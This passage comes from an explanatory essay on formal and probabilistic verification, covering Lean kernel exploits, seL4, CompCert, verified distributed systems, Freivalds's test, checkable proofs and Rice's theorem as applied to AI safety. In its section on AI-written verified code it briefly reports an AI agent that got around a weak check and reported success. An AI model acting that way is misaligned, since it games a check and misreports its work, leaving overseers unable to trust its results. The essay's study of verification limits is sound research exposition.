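The rec-missing-ih exploit is an example of an error that would almost never arise by chance. Lean's kernel kept a record of expressions it had already found to be equal. To save time, it checked this record only if two expressions had the same *hash*, a short number calculated from an expression's contents. Whether the kernel found two expressions equal could therefore depend on their hashes. The exploit used chosen constants and padding to make the hashes match while the kernel processed one part of a definition, but not while it generated a rule from that definition. The resulting rule supplied three arguments where four were expected, which led to a contradiction.

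Blocking one route to an exploit may leave another open. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* presents an exploit that works without hash collisions and uses a projection to extract data from a proposition. An old version of the official kernel and another checker, still-nanoda, both accept it. Selsam used OpenAI's internal models to generate a variant, presented in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, that uses no projection, so a rule against such projections would not stop it.

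Suppose two independent checkers each accept one in a million faulty proofs. By chance, both would accept only one in a trillion. But an attacker who can read their source code may only need to find one bug in each checker and build a proof that exploits both, as in the Collatz case. The second checker then adds to the work of finding bugs instead of multiplying it.

The more relevant number is the chance that a checker has a bug the attacker can find and use. If this chance is 30% for each checker, and the chances are independent, two checkers both have such a bug 9% of the time, and three all do 2.7% of the time. Additional checkers still help, especially because the attacker also needs a single proof that exploits a bug in every checker. But 9% is far higher than one in a trillion, and the chance rises as AI models get better at finding bugs.

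Updating checkers promptly also helps, because an attacker needs every checker to be vulnerable at the same time. After the Collatz incident, Lean's developers made nanoda a default part of their online checking service and began tracking its updates daily. They also offered support to people who look for bugs or write new kernels. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar in 1986, noting that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to avoid them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs fail differently. A verified checker such as con-leche goes further, because its soundness theorem covers inputs chosen by an attacker as well as accidental ones.

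## What does verifying a system part by part achieve?

Con-leche is small enough for one theorem to cover its whole checking algorithm. Most software is much larger, so developers who want to verify it usually use incremental verification, proving one part at a time. How much this achieves depends on which parts they have verified and how well those parts fit together.

### Measuring how much of a program is verified

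An ordinary program verifier gives a yes-or-no answer. A developer who has fixed nine problems out of ten gets the same "no" as one who has fixed none. *The Gradual Verifier*, by Arlt, Rubio-González and colleagues, presents GraVy, a tool that measures progress instead. For each statement in a Java program, GraVy tries to prove that the statement can never cause any of four common errors, such as dividing by zero or using an object that does not exist.

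Their example is a procedure that receives an object x and runs two statements, x.a = 1 and x.b = 2. If x is missing, the first statement fails. The second can't fail for this reason, because the program reaches it only if the first one worked. To detect this, GraVy first looks for paths through the program that end normally and marks every step on them. It then looks for paths through the remaining steps that end in an error. It finds an error path for the first statement but none for the second, so it reports only the second as safe.

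GraVy reported that 84% of the 209,683 statements it analysed in Hadoop, a widely used data-processing system, were safe. But only 40% of Hadoop's procedures were safe, because a procedure is safe only if all its statements are. The 84% also includes many statements that could never have caused the errors GraVy checked for. Among those that might have, about 70% were safe. These figures are not guarantees, because the prototype ignored integer overflow and the effects of running several tasks at once.

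A program that is 95% verified might never fail or might fail every time it runs, because its chance of failing depends on its inputs. Suppose a program of 20 statements adds up a day's sensor readings and divides the total by the number of readings. GraVy proves every statement safe except the division, which fails if there are no readings. The program never fails if the sensor always works, fails on 1% of days if the sensor sends nothing on one day in a hundred, and fails every day if someone unplugs the sensor. It is 95% verified in all three cases, because the percentage depends on the program's text. Adding 20 harmless statements would raise the figure to 97.5% without making the program any safer. The 19 safe statements might also calculate the wrong total, since GraVy checks only for certain errors.

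Arlt and colleagues did not say what percentage would be high enough. The figure is more useful for tracking progress on one program, and the list of unproven statements shows developers where to work next.

### How proofs of parts combine

A proof about one part usually has the form "if A, then G", where A is what the part assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees in return. Suppose a sorting program guarantees that its output is in order. A binary search program assumes that its input is in order, and guarantees that it will find any number in the list. The proofs combine as follows:

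A₁ → G₁, G₁ → A₂ and A₂ → G₂, so A₁ → G₂.

Neither part's own proof covers the middle step, G₁ → A₂, which connects the two parts. Suppose the sorting program treats numbers as text and sorts them alphabetically, so 9, 10, 25 becomes 10, 25, 9. The search program, which compares numbers by size, then searches for 9. It checks the middle item, 25, moves left to 10, and reports that 9 is missing. Both programs meet their own specifications and both proofs are valid, but the combination gives a wrong answer.

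Parts that depend on each other need more care. Suppose two programs exchange numbers, and each provably sends only positive numbers as long as it has received only positive ones. Neither will send a negative number, because the first message must be positive, and so must each later one if all those before it were. Suppose instead that each program provably sends a message once it has received one. Each may wait forever for the other to start, without violating either guarantee.

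Dividing a system into parts can save a lot of work. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. If a specification of size n takes n² units of work, then k separate parts of equal size take

k(n/k)² = n²/k.

Ten parts would therefore take a tenth of the work. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the specifications of the parts would almost certainly add up to more than the original specification. The parts also need compatible proofs. *Certified Software* points out that proofs of components in different program logics cannot be combined into a meaningful claim about the whole system, and recommends a single general logic that can express all the others.

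### CompCert and random testing

CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C. Its developers proved that if it successfully compiles a program whose behaviour the C standard defines, the resulting assembly code behaves as the program should. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in their output. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

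Six of the bugs that produced wrong code were in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the C program. In one case, CompCert wrongly used an unsigned comparison between −1 and a value that was always 0 or 1. An unsigned comparison treats −1 as 4,294,967,295, so −1 came out as the larger number. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a 16-bit limit on part of an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the oversized values.

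CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and could no longer get its development version to produce wrong code. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimise the program and which the proof covers, although it had found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers. This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, but Csmith's programs did not include floating-point arithmetic, text strings or recursion.

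Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed the bugs found in CompCert and concluded that none were in its verified parts. Most were in the final stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. But the CompCert bug that Böhme cites was in a verified analysis and could produce wrong code for programs with several source files. The disagreement may be about what counts as a bug in a verified part. CompCert's proof originally covered only programs compiled as a single unit, whereas most large C projects have many files that are compiled separately and then linked. CompCert's developers later extended the proof to cover separate compilation.

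### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to stay coordinated even when some of them crash or messages go missing. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

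- 11 in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified parts to the network and the disk
- 2 in the specifications
- 3 in the verification tools

They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and four unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. Those systems were larger and had many more users, so the totals are not directly comparable.

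Most of the bugs arose from false assumptions where parts of the system met. Verdi's server relied on a single network read to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, and a duplicated message could replace new data with old data. Another Verdi crash happened in code generated from a verified function. The function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

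A bug in IronFleet's tools was potentially worse. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, a build tool misread the output and reported success, so even a false claim would have passed. In another test, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they had set out to prove linearizability, a consistency property that, as they understood it, does not include this protection.

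A programming mistake in verified code goes undetected only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake, whereas a single mistake in the unverified shim layer is enough to cause a failure. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built testing tools that focus on the interfaces, and these tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### What seL4's developers have proved and assumed

The operating system kernel seL4 is one of the most thoroughly verified programs in use. Heiser reports that the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. According to seL4's developers, they establish the following properties, though not for every processor and configuration:

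- *Functional correctness*: the C code does what the specification states and nothing more.
- *Binary correctness*: the compiled machine code does what the C code states.
- *Security*: an application cannot change data, interfere with other applications' access to resources or learn their information without permission.
- *Correct initialisation*: a verified program sets up the system in the way the security proofs require.

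seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong.

| Area | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm processors, and similar amounts on others, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines start the kernel in the right state |
| Hardware | The processor works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches and address translation correctly |
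| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to work |
| Other devices | Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel |
| Side channels | For confidentiality only, the model includes every way that information can leak |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing leaks. They also assume that the logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked this proof correctly, but they consider the assumptions in the table much more likely to cause problems.

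They report that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since they completed that proof in 2009. During the same period, small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The release notes for version 16, from seL4 (2026), describe two security bugs that affected verified configurations, both in functions that the proofs assume to be correct. In one, present in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors, the kernel failed to check whether memory was still in use before performing a cache operation on it, so a program with the right permissions could crash the whole system. The other let one thread corrupt a register value belonging to another thread. A third bug, in a configuration without a proof, could let an attacker run code inside the kernel.

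Publishing the assumptions let people know where to look for these bugs, though it did not prevent them. The same release notes describe checking assumptions as one of the release's main aims.

### Verified code written by AI

AI agents now write both programs and proofs, and reviewers have found errors in much the same places. For example, testing the compression library lean-zip exposed bugs only outside its verified code. Building the library took about two months and 660 sessions with Claude Code, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026).

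*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) presents a collection of security software written by AI agents. An automated prover established 49,280 claims about the code, and the developers also ran 1,600 tests. Some defects remained despite the proofs. An encoder for post-quantum cryptography was correct for only one set of parameters, and a step that derives secret keys had items in the wrong order. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

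*Pre-QED* (2026) describes a larger project, OSS-Verify, which applies formal proof to existing open-source libraries. It starts from a *fuzz test*, a small program that feeds arbitrary inputs to a library. A Claude agent then tries to prove in Rocq that the test can never crash. If the agent finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the new version correct. Across 239 entry points in 123 libraries, the project exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. But each proof covers only one way of using a library, so a program that calls the library's functions in a different order may still run into bugs.

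The code that reports a result needs checking too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for the answers of automated solvers. Reviewers found a spurious proof at the unverified step where a checker outputs its result. The developers concluded that "a verified checker that prints the wrong verdict is unverified". The reviews also found defects in specifications. An audit in *Vero* (2026) confirmed 38 such defects across 9 of 43 verification tasks.

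Part-by-part reasoning can find bugs without formal proofs. *FM-Agent* (2026) uses a language model to check whether code meets its specification. For each piece of code, the model reasons from what holds before it runs to what must hold afterwards. This found 522 new bugs, 339 of them in one compiler. A simpler version, which asked the model directly whether the code met its specification, found only 57 in that compiler. But a language model can miss errors in its own reasoning, so finding no bugs this way is much weaker evidence that the code is correct than a proof would be.

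### What has to be proved again after a change

Suppose developers replace the sorting program with a faster one. They have to prove that the new program sorts, but the proof about the search program still stands because it relies only on receiving an ordered list. *Certified Software* counts this as a major advantage of verification, since developers can quickly check a local change against the component's specification. If the new program sorts from largest to smallest, its guarantee has changed, and they have to recheck every part that relied on the old guarantee. In general, a part can guarantee more or assume less without affecting the other proofs, but if it guarantees less or assumes more, developers have to recheck how it fits with the parts it connects to.

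Even a small change to an interface can disrupt the programs and proofs that depend on it. One of seL4's constants marks the top of the memory that applications can use, but on some platforms it is the last usable address and on others it is the address after that. Making it consistent would have broken existing programs and required changes to the proofs, so seL4's developers added a new constant and told people to stop using the old one.

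Larger changes can take years. A newer version of seL4 can limit how much processor time each task uses, so that less important tasks cannot hold up critical ones. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, verifying this version involved theorems about roughly 500 C functions. By July 2026 the developers had proved it correct on 64-bit RISC-V processors but were still working on the proof for 64-bit Arm.

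A change can also make an old false assumption harmful. Monniaux and Boulmé found that CompCert's specification omitted some of the registers that certain instructions overwrite. This did no harm, because CompCert never kept important data in those registers. But one of them holds a function's return address. On some processors, a common optimisation that leaves the address there would have produced wrong code, even though every proof about the new version would have succeeded.

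A guarantee can lapse even if the software stays the same. Researchers had calculated the longest time seL4 could take to respond on older Arm processors. Heiser says this analysis became outdated because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. The researchers have since redone it for open-source RISC-V processors.

Reusing proofs is harder for AI systems that developers retrain. Retraining can change most of a neural network's parameters at once, and the network usually has no separately specified parts, so a proof about the old network does not automatically apply to the new one. A proof about the surrounding software can still hold if it assumes nothing about what the network does. For example, seL4's security proofs show that the kernel limits what an application can do, whatever code the application contains, so replacing a model inside it does not invalidate them. If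 a proof assumes that the model will never request a dangerous action, developers have to justify that assumption again after every update.

AI agents can make it easier to re-prove software frequently, as OSS-Verify does when it repairs a library and proves the new version. But if an update also changes the specification, someone has to check that the new specification still requires the right behavior.

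## How much assurance can random checks give?

Probabilistic verification gives every part of the output a chance of being checked, whereas incremental verification provides no information about the parts not yet checked. The chance that random checks miss an error depends mostly on how much of the output the error affects.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose a fraction p of the lines in a long document are wrong, and a reader who recognises every wrong line picks n lines at random. The chance that all n are correct is

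(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the lines are wrong, a random sample of 300 lines has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every error. The length of the document hardly matters, just as an opinion poll needs about as many people in a small country as in a large one. In general, if n random lines are all correct, the reader can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

An error rate below 1% may be good enough for a list of addresses, but a single wrong step can make a proof worthless. Suppose a document has 17 million lines, like the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and one line is wrong. Someone who reads 10,000 random lines has a 10,000/17,000,000 chance of finding it, or about 0.06%. For a 95% chance, they would have to read 95% of the document. Even if 10,000 lines were wrong, a sample of 300 random lines would contain no errors 84% of the time.

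### Testing for very rare failures

Testing a program is also a kind of sampling, with inputs in place of lines. For software that runs continuously, such as flight controls, engineers usually count failures per hour. If failures happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is

e^(−λt).

To be 95% confident that a program's failure rate is below one per billion hours, testers need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. If the rate were one per billion hours, the chance of seeing no failures in that time would be about 5%.

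In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement, that the risk of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that only just met it would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and these systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

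They also examine two shortcuts. One is to run tests faster than real time. Testing would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to test each one, but flight controls process ten or more inputs per second. The other is to extrapolate from how the failure rate fell as testers removed earlier bugs. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

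Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result using Bayes' theorem. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for T hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

T / (T + t).

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance that it will run another 9,000 is 10%. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing. Anyone who wants that assurance from much less testing needs good grounds, before testing, to believe that the program is extremely reliable. Testing can miss faults that very rarely cause errors. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about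 once in 5,000 years of running.

These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. The sensor program in the previous section fails only on days with no readings, so it would pass a million tests that all included readings. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert results from one environment to another.

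Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the testing software works properly and whether the *test oracle*, which decides if each answer is right, can be trusted. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed at most one failure in ten million demands, while a later reactor design allowed only one in a billion.

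### Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication

Random checks can do much better than this if each check depends on the whole output. The sorting checker that multiplied the items together had a four-in-a-million chance of missing one wrong number, because every item affected the product. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a similar check for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers.

The usual way to multiply two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but none needs as few as n² steps for large matrices. Suppose somebody supplies a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. One round of Freivalds's test goes as follows:

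1. Toss a coin n times to make a column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, to get A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r to get Cr.
4. Accept C if the two answers are the same, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes n² multiplications, so a round takes 3n². If n is 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose that C has 51 in place of 50. There are four equally likely choices of r:

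| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The round misses this error half the time, and no error in any matrix can do better. To see why, let D be the difference C − AB. If C is wrong, D contains at least one number that is not zero. Call it d, and suppose it is in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every number in Dr is zero, and the number in row i is

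d × rⱼ + (a sum that does not involve rⱼ).

If we toss the coin for rⱼ last, the sum in brackets is already fixed by then. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two values. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most one half.

Each round uses new coin tosses, so the chance that 20 rounds all miss an error is at most (1/2)²⁰, or less than one in a million. For the larger matrices above, 20 rounds take six billion multiplications, under 1% of the work of multiplying the matrices. A correct product always passes. The checker can also choose each number in r from a billion possibilities instead of two. At most one of them can hide the error, so a single round has at most a one in a billion chance of missing it.

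Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so this test is useful to people who run models on hardware they do not trust. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) presents measurements of ten-round tests on three kinds of chip. The test's computation, relative to the multiplication's, falls in proportion as the matrices get larger. But AI chips usually round their results, so A(Br) and Cr may differ slightly even if C is right. A checker must allow small differences to avoid rejecting correct work, but it may then accept small errors. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) therefore uses a variant of the test designed for rounded numbers.

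### Making one error show up in many places

A language model often has to multiply a matrix by a single column. Freivalds's test saves no work here, because it takes as much work as the multiplication. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) considered checking only a few of the numbers in the result, but sampling can easily miss a rare error. If one number in 10,000 is wrong, checking 100 of them finds it only 1% of the time. They solved this with an *error-correcting code*, which rewrites data so that a small change affects much of the rewritten version.

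Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, illustrates one such code with the lists 2, 1, 1 and 2, 1, 0, which differ only in the last number. The code uses each list as the coefficients of a polynomial, giving 2 + x + x² and 2 + x. It then calculates each polynomial's value for every whole number x from 0 to 10, keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
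|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + x + x² | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The original lists differ in one place out of three, but the rewritten lists differ in ten out of eleven. In general, two different polynomials with n coefficients agree for at most n − 1 values of x. If the lists have a million numbers and the code uses a prime number near two billion instead of 11, checking one random place reveals any difference more than 99.9% of the time.

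Merbaum and colleagues used a different code that is faster to compute. The model's weights are public, so anyone can prepare or check the encoded matrices in advance. With this method, a laptop could check the output of Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The laptop could not run the model, which has 400 billion parameters, by itself. The check establishes that the answer came from that model, but the answer may still be wrong.

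### Proofs that a checker can sample

Someone checking a proof has no correct version to compare it with, so a code alone is not enough. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, showed how to rewrite any formal proof so that a program can check it by looking at a few random places. They called the result a transparent proof, and the usual name today is a *probabilistically checkable proof*. In outline, the method works like this:

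1. Record every step of an ordinary computation that checks the proof.
2. Turn this record into a colouring of a standard network, with a rule that only certain pairs of colours may be neighbours. Any mistake in the proof produces at least one forbidden pair.
3. Rewrite the colours as values of polynomials, and rewrite the rule as equations that these polynomials have to satisfy. A single forbidden pair, which would be almost impossible to find by sampling the network, now causes inconsistencies throughout the rewritten proof.
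4. Look up a few random places and test whether the values there fit together.

A correct proof always passes. If the theorem has no proof, anything submitted as one will fail most of the time, and repeating the check makes a false acceptance as unlikely as the user wants. The work of checking grows only with a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Logarithms grow very slowly. Babai and colleagues note that even the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is less than 300. A later result, the PCP theorem, showed that the checker needs to read only a fixed number of places in the proof, however long it is.

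The same method works for computations, because a record of a computation is much like a proof that its output is right. Babai and colleagues claimed that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if their software is unreliable and their hardware untested. Only the checker has to be reliable. It is tiny, could be built into hardware, and would work for every problem. This doesn't end the regress of verifiers, but it makes the part people have to trust very small compared with what it checks.

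### Questioning the prover

In an *interactive proof*, the checker asks questions instead of examining a finished document. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) gives the example of a colour-blind checker and a person who claims that two wallets are different colours. The checker holds the wallets behind her back, switches them or not at random, and asks which one is red. Someone who cannot tell them apart has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the checker good evidence that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

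Interactive proofs can also check computations. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a system in which a server runs a program for a client and then proves that the result is correct. The client's work is nearly proportional to the length of the input, so checking the result may take far less work than running the program. Related ideas underlie some proposals for supervising advanced AI systems by having them debate one another.

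Unlike an ordinary written proof, a transcript of the conversation may convince nobody except the checker who asked the questions. The questions have to be unpredictable, and, as Thaler explains, a third party cannot tell whether the prover knew them in advance.

A prover that answers questions one at a time can also adjust its later answers to fit the earlier questions, which it could not do if it had written down the whole proof first. Babai and colleagues suggest asking a separate copy of the prover one of the same questions, chosen at random, and rejecting the proof if the answers differ. This works only if the copies cannot communicate, and Thaler likens this sort of arrangement to interrogating suspects in separate rooms.

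### What these methods require

Probabilistically checkable proofs need a completely formal claim. The statement of a theorem has to include all its definitions, axioms and rules of inference, which can make it very long. Babai and colleagues also require the statement to be encoded with an error-correcting code. Otherwise someone could change one symbol and supply a valid proof of the altered theorem, and a checker that reads only a few places would probably not detect the change.

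This is a serious obstacle to Carlson's proposal to use interactive proofs to show that advanced AI systems are safe. Carlson says this would require a property to prove, a suitable way to represent it, a proof method that works on that representation, and a source of random numbers. But Carlson admits that the field has no precise definition of safety.

As with the sorting checker, whoever produced the output must not be able to predict the random choices. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a system that meets this requirement by fixing the claimed product before drawing the random numbers in secret.

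Extra rounds cannot make up for a faulty checker. Suppose a program for Freivalds's test has a one in a thousand chance of containing a bug that makes it accept everything. The chance of missing an error is then about 0.1% after 20 rounds and still about 0.1% after 100.

Rewriting a proof can also take a lot of computation. Babai and colleagues showed that a proof of length N can be rewritten in about N^(1+ε) steps, for any ε above zero. A smaller ε makes the rewriting faster but the checking slower. Ignoring constant factors, rewriting a proof with a billion steps would take about 8 billion steps if ε is 0.1 and about 32 trillion if it is 0.5. According to Thaler, simple implementations of the early theory would have taken trillions of years to prove even very short computations correct.

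The computation required has fallen enormously since then, and the survey *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* describes a field that has moved from theoretically possible to nearly practical. But Merbaum and colleagues report that FlashProve, a leading system for proving what a language model computed, takes 58.8 seconds on a powerful chip to prove one token of Llama 4's output, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds.

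Many practical systems avoid sending the whole rewritten proof by using cryptography to stop the prover from changing its answers. Their guarantee is weaker because proofs of false claims exist that would pass the check. The user has to assume that finding one would take an unrealistic amount of computing power.

### Are ordinary proofs also only probably correct?

In the 1970s, Michael Rabin developed a fast random test for primes. It builds on the fact that if n is prime and b is a smaller positive number, then bⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15 and b = 2, the remainder is 4, so 15 is not prime. Some non-prime numbers pass this simple test for many choices of b, but one round of Rabin's stronger version, with b chosen at random, misses such a number at most a quarter of the time. After k independent rounds, the chance of a miss is at most 1/4ᵏ.

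Mathematicians disagreed about whether passing such a test amounted to a proof. Yampolskiy quotes a summary of the argument that it did, or at least that it was no different in principle from an ordinary proof. On this view, both carry some probability of error, and many ordinary proofs may be more likely to be wrong. Another writer he quotes argued that a proof is less likely to be correct the longer it gets, so that "all really deep theorems are false", or at best unproved.

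If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a proof with 10,000 steps would be free of errors only 37% of the time, and one with 100,000 steps almost never. But these figures overstate the risk that a theorem is false, because a mistake in a proof can be easy to repair, and a theorem can be true even if its published proof is wrong. Mathematicians also test results in other ways, such as by comparing them with special cases they already understand.

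The argument is right that reading an ordinary proof does not provide certainty, but a random test, unlike an ordinary proof, has a known limit on its error rate. Nobody can say whether a referee misses one serious mistake in ten or one in a hundred, and several referees may miss the same one. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that it would be hard to assign a probability of error to a proof about software. In 2011 they complained that people were still not collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Running more rounds of Rabin's test lowers the limit on its error rate. Carlson criticises Yampolskiy for saying that probabilistic proofs have limited accuracy without saying how small the error can be made.

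The chance that a number that passes is not prime depends on how common primes are, as well as on the test's error rate, just as with defective programs. As Carlson explains, an error rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ therefore does not mean that a number that passes has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of not being prime. Roughly one in a thousand numbers with about 430 digits is prime. If we gave 1,000 of them a single round of Rabin's test, the one prime would pass, but so might as many as 250 others. After 20 rounds, the chance that any of the others would pass is below one in a billion.

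The limit on a random test's error rate also comes from an ordinary proof, which could be mistaken. But the proof for Freivalds's test is only a few sentences long, and it applies to every matrix product checked this way.

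## Can the behaviour of an AI system be verified in general?

Random tests can confirm that an answer came from a particular language model, but not that the model will behave well on other inputs. Several researchers have argued that no method could establish such good behaviour for AI systems in general. Some of their arguments apply equally to all software, while others rest on a 1953 theorem about the limits of any program that analyses other programs.

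### Yampolskiy's argument

In his 2016 paper, Yampolskiy applies the regress of verifiers to AI. He argues that nobody can fully verify a verifier and that an AI system can serve as one, so nobody can fully verify an AI system. He concludes that AI is "potentially unsafe". He repeated the claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

The step about serving as a verifier adds nothing to the argument, because Yampolskiy applies the same regress to all proofs and all software, including programs that never verify anything. Being a verifier also doesn't make a program harder to verify, since Con-leche is a verifier and has a soundness proof, which most ordinary programs lack. The argument therefore shows only that nobody can be completely certain about an AI system, or even about a sorting program.

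Symons and Horner (2019) reach a similar conclusion without mentioning AI. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, they argue that no method can verify all software. In their example, a program of 1,000 lines with a two-way choice every ten lines can have 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to test. But they concede that probably nobody in software verification is looking for a fully general method.

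Unlike most software, AI systems learn new behaviour and act in situations their designers did not foresee. Yampolskiy suggests that the more capable a system is, the less likely it is to be predictable, controllable or verifiable. He quotes Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4, as saying that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe".

We can often prove limits on behaviour that we cannot predict. Programmers may be unable to predict a chess program's moves, but they can still prove that it never makes an illegal one. Similarly, seL4's proofs constrain any application running on it. Unpredictability is a much bigger problem when safety depends on which permitted action a system takes.

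Yampolskiy also quotes David Jilk's more precise claim that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent absolutely conforms to a given set of rules. For a large class of rules, this follows from Rice's theorem.

### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. "Never returns a negative number" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not. Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

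The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm H could do this. Then we could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If H predicts that the program stops, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops. When we give G its own code, G does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong.

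Now suppose that an algorithm R could decide whether any program is safe. A program that runs forever without doing anything is safe, and we can choose some unsafe program q. To find out whether a program p stops on an input w, we write a new program that does the following:

1. Run p on w and ignore the result.
2. If p stops, do whatever q does.

If p stops on w, the new program behaves like q and is unsafe. If p never stops, the new program never reaches the second step, so it is safe. We could therefore use R to determine whether p stops on w, but no algorithm can do this for every p and w. If a program that does nothing lacks the property, we choose a q that has it, and the same argument works with R's answers reversed.

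*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) extends this kind of result to a gatekeeper that decides whether AI-written programs may run. One example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. An algorithm that could decide the safety of every program would settle the conjecture, along with many other open problems.

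Running an unsafe program for long enough will reveal the forbidden action, but no amount of running can prove that a program will never take it. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, no general method can confirm either that a program follows the rule or that it breaks it.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer about every program's behaviour. Proofs about particular programs, such as seL4 and CompCert, are still possible. A checker can also be right every time it gives a verdict, as long as it can sometimes answer "unknown".

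Engineers can therefore avoid the problem by restricting which programs they accept or how those programs run. Pérez-Acle lists several systems that do this, each with a trade-off.

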